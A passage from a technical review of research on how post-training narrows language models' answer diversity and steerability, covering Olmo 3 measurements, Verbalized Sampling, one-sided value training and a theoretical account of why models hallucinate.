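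For meaning, the researchers used an embedding model, a separate network that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. If $e_i$ is the list for answer $i$, the semantic diversity of $K$ answers is the average distance between pairs:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

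The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. One puts them in a $K\times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how the answers spread over independent directions:

$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. The logical measure uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It is near 0 if the answers all imply each other, near 1 if they are independent, and above 1 if contradictions predominate.

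The semantic scores are better for comparing models than for counting ideas. Suppose eight of the sixteen answers are one sentence about a river, the other eight are one sentence about a thief, and the cosine similarity between the two sentences is 0.7. The semantic diversity is then only 0.16 and the Vendi score 1.5, although the answers contain two ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues, using another embedding model, found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas. They also point out that nobody has validated such a measure on the prompts and at the scale of current studies. In a 2021 test by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but human raters still did better.

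### Losses at each stage

The study covers thirteen Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion weights: the base model, the Think and Instruct variants after each of their three post-training stages, and six RL-Zero models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 15 tasks include summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning text before measuring variety, so the results describe only final answers.

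The table gives the average change in semantic diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Variant | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

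Instruct's −38 after SFT is measured against the original base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. That training therefore raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had less variety left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are all alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison are alike too, so DPO has little effect.

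Some changes went in the opposite direction from the average. On GSM8K math problems, for example, DPO increased Instruct's variety, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37% of the base level.

All these figures apply to answers sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. In the running example, this temperature changes the base model's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. A and B then add up to more than 0.95, so top-p discards C. The researchers used the same settings for every model to keep the comparison fair, although the base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1. At that temperature every model would give more varied answers, and the share of variety that post-training removes could be larger or smaller.

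Think's stories varied more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning, with lexical diversity rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the lexical rise may only reflect the base model repeating itself, since repetition within a story also lowers the lexical score. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished models express identical content in varied language. That seems too strong, because their logical measure hardly changed for Think's stories, from 1.16 to 1.12, so the stories still contradicted each other about as much as before.

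Think and Instruct lost variety, but a language model acting as judge chose both models' stories over the base model's about 97% of the time. It chose the RL-Zero models' stories over the base model's only about half the time, though those models kept practically all the base model's variety in stories.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had improved little, and training that barely changes a model will preserve most of its variety. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved 66.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval on a single attempt, up from the base model's 1.6%, and its answers there were more varied than the base model's. A large gain in accuracy therefore does not always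 require a loss of variety.

### Wrong answers and right ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives less varied answers, because a problem can have many wrong answers, and few users would miss those. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first for all 16 answers and then for only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the diversity of the correct answers would have stayed the same.

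On GSM8K, the figure for all answers fell by 0.121 between the base model and Think, from 0.172 to 0.051. Among correct answers it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the loss therefore remains after one sets the wrong answers aside. The researchers report these shares for the tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) | 83% |
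| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval | under 10% |

The programming figures are the least certain. For Instruct on MBPP, the paper's detailed results imply 62% instead of 38%. On HumanEval, the base model solved very few problems, and correct answers can be compared only on problems where it produced at least two. Those were probably the easiest problems, for which correct programs tend to look alike whoever writes them.

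The narrowing among correct answers also limits the gains from majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning text were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

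Voting lowered accuracy for nearly every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, while Instruct's barely changed. The misconception was already the most common answer before post-training, as expected of a model that copies the frequencies of human text. Karouzos and colleagues instead blame the loss of diversity, which they say amplifies the error when the most common answer is wrong.

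### Answers without the reasoning text

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a long chain of reasoning might lead every sample to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer immediately.

Removing the reasoning mostly did not restore variety. Averaged over the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model's semantic diversity was 0.118 both with and without the reasoning. Without it, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. The reasoning made the model more accurate, but the lack of variety came from the model's weights.

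Summaries are an exception to the paper's claim that suppressing the reasoning never restored diversity. In its detailed results, the semantic diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled without reasoning, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Variety also rose on both sets of news articles. But the summaries became worse. For one of the news collections, the judge preferred Think's summaries to human-written ones 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. The researchers did not calculate the diversity of good summaries alone, so some or all of the recovered variety may come from bad ones. The model had also learned to reason before answering, so its behaviour with an empty reasoning block is not a reliable guide to a model trained to answer directly.

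### The same loss with different data

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so a model that minimizes it perfectly reproduces the frequencies in the examples. If the examples were as varied as the base model's answers, such a model would lose no variety. The 62% loss of variety in Think's SFT therefore seems to come from the examples, or from imperfect learning from them, rather than from the form of the objective.

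The examples were narrow in that two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of them. Suppose one of these teachers gives answers A, B and C 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, the other gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and each writes half of the examples. The student's training loss is lowest when it matches the average, which is 84%, 14.5% and 1.5%. C then falls from 10% in the base model to 1.5%, even though no rater or checker gave it a low score.

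Both teachers had gone through post-training, so their narrowness may come from other objectives. SFT on data from a post-trained model can pass on the effects of preference optimisation or reinforcement learning to a student that has had neither. This doesn't change the conclusion about the next-token loss.

Instruct provides a partial test. Its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, and contained no reasoning text. Training on them raised semantic diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, diversity had fallen from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 after Think's SFT, and it rose to 0.327 after Instruct's. Some of the recovered variety came from new mistakes, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%. But correct answers also became more varied, and their diversity on GSM8K rose from 0.060 to 0.098. The same training loss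 thus lowered variety with one set of examples and raised it with another.

The two rounds of SFT started from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Further training on almost anything new might make a very uniform model's answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the loss of variety "co-varies" with the data. A better test would train two copies of the base model, one on each set of examples, and compare them.

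The data made less difference to the final result. Think and Instruct ended at 38% and 34%, although they lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the SFT data determine when and how suddenly variety disappears, but that changing the final level would require a different algorithm. Two variants from one family are weak evidence for a general minimum, particularly since they share a round of SFT and use the same pool of prompts for DPO. Still, Instruct's fall from 62% to 39% during DPO is what one would expect from an objective with a narrow optimum. Developers who broaden their SFT examples may therefore lose much of the benefit during DPO.

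### When models vary too much

If the next-token loss does not itself narrow answers, SFT on varied human answers should add variety to a model that gives similar answers each time. It should also be possible for a model's answers to vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests both predictions by comparing models' answers with those of a population of people instead of those of a base model.

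The paper measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $p$ it is

$$C(p)=\sum_x p(x)^2$$

If people answer A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their collision probability is 0.46. A model that gives those answers with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 has a collision probability of 0.65. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one is 1.41, and a ratio above 1 means the model varies too little. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a ratio of 0.72, so it varies too much, which the researchers call over-dispersion.

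They then ask what to expect from SFT on a limited number of examples. Let $q$ be the distribution that a fine-tuned model learns, which depends partly on which examples happened to be in its training set, and let $b$ be its average error over many such training sets. The expected difference in collision probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\underbrace{\text{variance of }q}_{\ge 0}+\underbrace{\sum_x b(x)^2}_{\ge 0}+\underbrace{2\sum_x p(x)\,b(x)}_{\text{either sign}}$$

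The variance term alone can make models' answers too alike. Suppose many models each learn from ten human answers and copy their frequencies exactly. Averaged over all the models, the probabilities are correct, so $b$ is zero. But any one sample of ten is likely to contain too many of some answer, and the expected collision probability is 0.514 instead of 0.46. The last term can be negative and outweigh the other two. For a model that has learned nothing yet and gives all three answers equal probability, the three terms are 0, 0.127 and −0.253, so its collision probability is 0.127 too low.

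More data should reduce both kinds of error. The paper proves that the model's collision probability differs from the population's by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is the KL divergence from the population to the model. If the excess loss is 0.01 nats per answer, the collision probability can be wrong by at most 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts because the excess loss accumulates over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has an excess loss of 5 nats. The bound is then above 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1.

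In the first experiment, the researchers trained 20,000 small transformers on two artificial languages whose true frequencies they knew. Under the ordinary next-token loss, models that started from random weights were too varied when they had the least data and too uniform at most larger sample sizes.

The second experiment used three large opinion surveys and four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The researchers asked each model to answer as a member of a demographic group and compared its probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. Smaller training sets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The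 fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to that level, but early fine-tuning on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data lowered it again.

For longer answers, the researchers used programs that people had written for coding problems, and measured how similar two programs were in structure instead of whether they matched exactly. Before fine-tuning, programs from both Gemma models varied less than the human ones, and programs from both Qwen models varied more. Training on the human programs moved all four models closer to the human level. The Qwen models' extra variety may not be useful, since some of it could come from errors. The human programs had all passed the tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

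These results support the view that SFT narrows answers because of its data. In the surveys, three models whose answers had varied little became more varied when trained with the next-token loss on examples from a varied population. The evidence is strongest for multiple-choice answers, and little of it applies to essays or advice. A model can also match the human collision probability without giving each answer as often as people do. A model that gave C 60% of the time and A 10% would have a perfect ratio of 1, and removing an answer that one person in a thousand gives would change the ratio by only about 0.2%.

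### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested 25 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

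A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The paper compares it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Its current version warns that this is "not a matched baseline", and leaves open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, post-training, memorisation or contamination with other models' text. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the comparison in more detail. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air share neither topic nor vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same request, from people or models, would be more alike.

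They propose a stricter comparison, between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They looked for such pairs among answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. When a language model read the answers and labelled their ideas, the pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When an algorithm instead grouped the answers by their embeddings, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. Two answers with different central ideas can therefore have a high cosine similarity because they share a topic, length and tone.

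The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what count a group of truly diverse writers would produce. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is below that, but above the count of one that would be possible if each model had a distinctive way of answering.

Some of the original finding holds up under the stricter comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so models repeat ideas more often than the form of the request explains. This hasn't changed much with newer models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

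The finding that answers concentrate on one idea also holds up, and it does not depend on embeddings. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors about time and in 90.2% of those from the original study. But time is among the least varied of the twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original paper's conclusion that the remedy must come from training, because they increased measured variety by rewording the prompt.

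*Artificial Hivemind* also compared reward models' scores with human ratings for some of the requests, averaging the ratings of 25 people for each answer. The scores and ratings agreed less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If reward models give such answers different scores for no good reason, preference optimisation with a weak KL penalty will turn those differences into a strong preference for one answer. But part of the lower agreement is a statistical effect. When the human ratings barely differ, even small errors in a reward model can change the order of the answers, so the correlation would fall even for a good reward model.

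Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a model that copied human writing perfectly might use it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three of the prompts, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

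## Whether the missing answers can be had by asking

A model that nearly always compares time to a river may still write a good metaphor comparing it to a thief if asked. The losses in the previous section concern what models say when the prompt leaves the idea or view open. Post-training could narrow these default answers without affecting steerability, the ability to give another kind of answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested default answers and steerability separately and found that training towards one view can damage both, at least when all the training favours that view. Other experiments show that a different prompt recovers much of the variety missing from ordinary assistants.

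### Training towards one side of a disagreement

The test questions come from CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The two answers represent opposite poles of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, and the collection covers six dimensions. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

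They then gave each trained model three kinds of prompt. In the neutral prompt, they asked which of the two actions the model would take. In the steering prompt, they described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition prompt, they asked only which action fitted the principle better. A question counted as steerable if the model followed the instruction for both poles, so a model that always gave the same answer regardless of the instruction would score zero. The same rule applied to recognition.

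The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on questions it had not seen in training. The last row describes a fix the researchers tried afterwards.

| Stage | Trained side chosen by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further SFT on recognition questions | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 training steps of one question each. The final figures were almost the same for questions about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of training. The models had therefore learned a general preference, not just the answers to particular questions.

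The SFT objective did not require this loss of steerability. It reaches its optimum when the model gives the trained answer with probability 1 on the training prompts, which were all neutral. A model that always picks the individualist answer meets this condition, and so does one that picks it unless the user requests the other. Training produced something close to the first model. This is another case in which the network and training method, rather than the objective, determine behaviour outside the training data.

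The strength of the KL penalty affected steerability. (Here β is the penalty's weight, converted from the paper's β, which is the inverse.) With DPO, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% at a β of 0.05. A model can therefore have a very narrow default and still be largely able to take the other side. With RLHF, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at a β of 0.2 to 92% at 0.001, and steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster when the penalty was weaker.

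Disagreement in the preference data helped only when the split was nearly even. At a β of 0.001, the default still reached 93% when 25% of the training questions favoured the opposite pole, because the reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on nearly every question. When 45% favoured the opposite pole, the default reached 70%.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two reasons why steering might fail: the model can no longer tell which answer fits the requested view (a "can't" failure), or it can tell but gives its trained answer anyway (a "won't" failure). On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to "can't" and only a small share to "won't".

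A retraining experiment supports a link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained the Llama models whose steerability had collapsed on recognition questions, with examples for both poles but no steering prompts. Steerability returned to 95%. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, but it fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

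The trained models may still be able to give the answers they stopped choosing. A model that has learned to pick one kind of answer regardless of the surrounding text would fail the recognition test even if it still had the concept of collectivism. Free-form answers suggest that something like this happened. The researchers removed the answer options, told the models to argue for a given pole in their own words, and had a language model score the results from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. For the pole opposed to training, Llama's score fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 after 1,314 steps. At that point it was steerable on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but its free-form answers still leaned, on average, towards the pole opposed to training.

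The default carried over to free-form answers. On neutral prompts, Llama's score for agreement with the trained side rose from 4.00 to 6.09, though it was trained only on multiple-choice questions.

The effect of β on steerability did not carry over to free-form tests after RLHF. Steerability fell as training went on, but it ended lower at a β of 0.1 (4.31) than at 0.001 (5.38). This may be because the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so the model could drift in every other respect without being penalized. An ordinary KL penalty covers all possible answers. At a β of 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the probability on average, down from over 90%, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-form answers as malformed. General damage to the models probably explains some of the lost steerability.

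In a replication with questions from Pew opinion surveys, Llama's steerability fell from 46% to 31% after SFT towards the majority view of one political group, but its recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

The researchers used one-sided training so that they could attribute any loss to it, and they say it does not describe deployed models. Companies train assistants on many values at once and to follow instructions, which may protect steerability. The study shows that post-training can destroy steerability in a particular format, but not how much of it today's assistants have lost.

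### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the method behind the earlier example of US states, tests how much variety remains in models after normal post-training. The user asks the model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can also ask for unusual answers by setting an upper limit on those probabilities, such as 0.10.

Asking for a list can produce answers that repeated sampling misses, because each item in a list depends on the items before it. Suppose that after post-training, a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Three separate requests produce C at least once in only 6% of cases, because each response is independent of the others. If the user instead asks for a list of three different answers, the model cannot repeat A or B, so the list must include C.

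Zhang and colleagues make a more general argument about a model that always gives its most probable response. Asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke. Asked for five, it gives a typical list, which contains different jokes. If it is also asked for probabilities, they argue, its response approximates the distribution of answers that the base model learned from its training text. Post-training may therefore have collapsed the model's distribution over whole responses without removing the variety within one response. The same reasoning implies that a fully collapsed model would return the same five jokes every time.

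In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. One task was to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". In all three published examples from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at work. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones from the same companies, and the quality of their writing suffered less.

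People also judged the answers to be more varied. They rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all the improvement in jokes, but most of the improvement in poems and stories required asking for probabilities too.

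The probabilities seem less useful for questions with a definite set of correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the simple prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of GPT-4o's gap came from putting the instruction in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, since a plain request there covered only 76.3%.

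More varied answers can also be more useful. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, then used the questions to fine-tune smaller models. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from ordinary prompts, but rose to 34.3% with those from plain lists and 36.1% with those from Verbalized Sampling.

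### What the stated probabilities match

When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. In nats, that is roughly the divergence between the distributions (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) in the running example. The match is good overall, but with a divergence of that size, a rare answer could still appear at only a fifth of its proper frequency.

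The stated numbers describe a distribution, and the model produces them as text like any other answer. They are not the model's own probabilities of giving each answer, since repeated requests for a single state still produce only a few different states. The frequency of a state's name in web text is also only one possible target, and someone who wants states in proportion to their population needs a different one.

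Zhang and colleagues also compared models with people, using records of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. Models played the potential donor, writing several candidate replies at each turn and choosing one. This brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one than ordinary prompts did. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched the human distribution about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

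For less familiar quantities, different models give different numbers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models state the probability that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. When the researchers repeated the request, each model soon settled on the same few top destinations. But Llama models of different sizes, from 8 to 405 billion weights, gave very different distributions, and their agreement on the five most likely destinations was below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the model affected the answers more than rewording the prompt. The researchers did not compare the answers with actual travel, but distributions that differ this much cannot all match it, so a model that states the same probabilities every time may still be wrong.

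### Changing the wording of the request

Some rewordings of the prompt help even when the user asks for only one answer. *Artificial Hivemind* called for a remedy in training, partly because min-p, a sampling method, barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They then tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" on twelve topics and fifteen models, with 50 answers for each combination.

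One prompt added only the word "creative". Another told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. A third cast the model as a poet known for startling images and had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in. Within single models, the average rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The poet prompt produced the shortest answers, so longer answers cannot explain the increase.

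The evidence for new ideas is weaker. A language model sorted the answers by their central idea, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those answers might contain original ideas or merely obscure ones. The researchers did not establish whether the metaphors were good, so the test shows that rewording can weaken the default, but not that it makes models more inventive.

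### Training that preserves steerability

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current instruction-tuned models struggle with steerability, which suggests that the problem is not limited to deliberately one-sided training. According to Dierking and colleagues, its test tasks give a model a few of a person's answers and require it to imitate that person. The model must therefore infer the person's view from examples instead of following an explicit instruction.

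*Spectrum Tuning* proposes further post-training on a collection of such tasks as a remedy. On new tasks from other data sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was equal in ten, higher in three and lower in two. With free-form text, they matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons, beat it in four and did worse in one. The method thus mostly keeps an ability the base model already had, which shows that post-training need not remove it.

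*PRISM* (2026) similarly trains models to vary their answers on demand and reports that this preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, instead changes the default. The developer chooses a target $q$, which gives the share of answers that should express each perspective $s$. The objective keeps the expected reward and the KL penalty but adds a second penalty, with weight κ, for departing from the target. At the optimum, the shares of the perspectives are

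$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\kappa}}\;q(s)^{\frac{\kappa}{\beta+\kappa}}$$

Here $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share each perspective would have without the target. Within a perspective, the answers keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF. Suppose perspectives A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the developer wants equal shares. Ordinary RLHF with a β of 0.01 gives C almost all of the probability. Adding the target with a κ of 1 changes the shares to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38.

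The target applies to ideas instead of single texts, so this formula doesn't favour ideas with many good wordings, as MARA tends to. The developer still has to list the perspectives and decide how often each should appear.

A language model rated each answer's stance on the seven-point scale, and the researchers pooled the ratings over all questions on a dimension. They ran two preliminary experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each experiment rewarded answers on one side of one dimension and set a target distribution for another dimension. In the first, the rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Because the ratings were pooled, a model could meet the target by always taking one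 side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

### Default or ability

Zhang and colleagues repeated their poem test on successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model family built on a 70-billion-weight Llama base model. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, diversity was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was about 30% after both. DPO therefore made the model's default answers less diverse but hardly changed how diverse its answers could be on request.

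The gap between 30% and 45% already existed after SFT, and this prompt did not close it. The gap could reflect a loss of ability, but other prompts might recover more, and some of the base model's variety may have been poor continuations. Since models also differ in how well they follow instructions, a comparison with a base model cannot show whether the ability was lost.

For open-ended writing and simple lists, most of the measured narrowing after preference optimisation is a change in the model's default answers rather than a loss of ability. The clearest loss of ability appeared in the one-sided experiments, where even a forceful instruction almost never produced the other answer in a multiple-choice test. That loss was partly specific to the format, and further training reversed it, so the models had kept much of what they needed to give the other answer. A developer can do that training,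 but someone who has only a chat window cannot, and so has no way to get an answer that no prompt produces.

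## Admitting ignorance and contradicting the user

Training can discourage models from saying "I don't know" or "you are mistaken". The model's default matters most for such replies because users can't simply request them when they're needed, as they could an unusual metaphor. People with a false belief rarely know to ask for a correction, and nobody can tell from a question alone whether the model lacks the answer.

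### False answers from true text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-trained base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Researchers usually call plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The proof compares writing valid text with the seemingly easier task of telling valid texts from invalid ones.

Take a set of plausible texts, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ contain errors. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are random errors. To use the language model as a classifier, one accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Whenever the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error at least twice as often as it occurs in the test. Whenever it rejects a valid text, the model has given that text very little probability. If the model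 and the data put the same total probability below the threshold, the model must spend the missing share on other texts down there, and nearly all of those are errors. Adding up both cases gives

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the data. It is normally small after next-token training, because if it were large, multiplying the model's probabilities for all those texts by a common factor would lower the loss.

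Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies half of the test, δ is zero, and the bound on the error rate is 99.7%, which is also how often the model would be wrong.

To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, about 20% of the birthdays in comparable new text will belong to people the corpus doesn't cover. A model that supplies dates as often as people do will get nearly all of those wrong. For $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are facts seen once, the theorem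 states that with 99% probability

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With $s$ at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, since the theorem already allows for it. Writers who admit ignorance are describing gaps in their own knowledge, so a model that copies how often they do this will admit ignorance about the wrong questions.

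The theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern, so it does not account for all errors. Invented references have been a well-known failure of language models, even though authors, publishers and libraries repeat the titles of real publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network may be a poor way to store such records. They also describe DeepSeek-V3 answering "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Its reasoning counterpart, R1, spells the word out and finds one.

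### Why the proof allows honest models

Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that false answers are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The training text in the birthday example always gives a date, so a model that always admits ignorance has a δ of 1, and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors if it admits ignorance more often than its training text does. Next-token training discourages this, but later training doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

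A model that perfectly predicted error-free text would make no errors. The bound arises because the model has too little data to reach that optimum and the loss requires it to distribute all its probability among possible texts.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) recounts a stronger claim from 2024, when Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on every input. If the ground truth for each question is its answer, the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure. The two results are compatible, because a model that cannot answer everything can still decline to answer.

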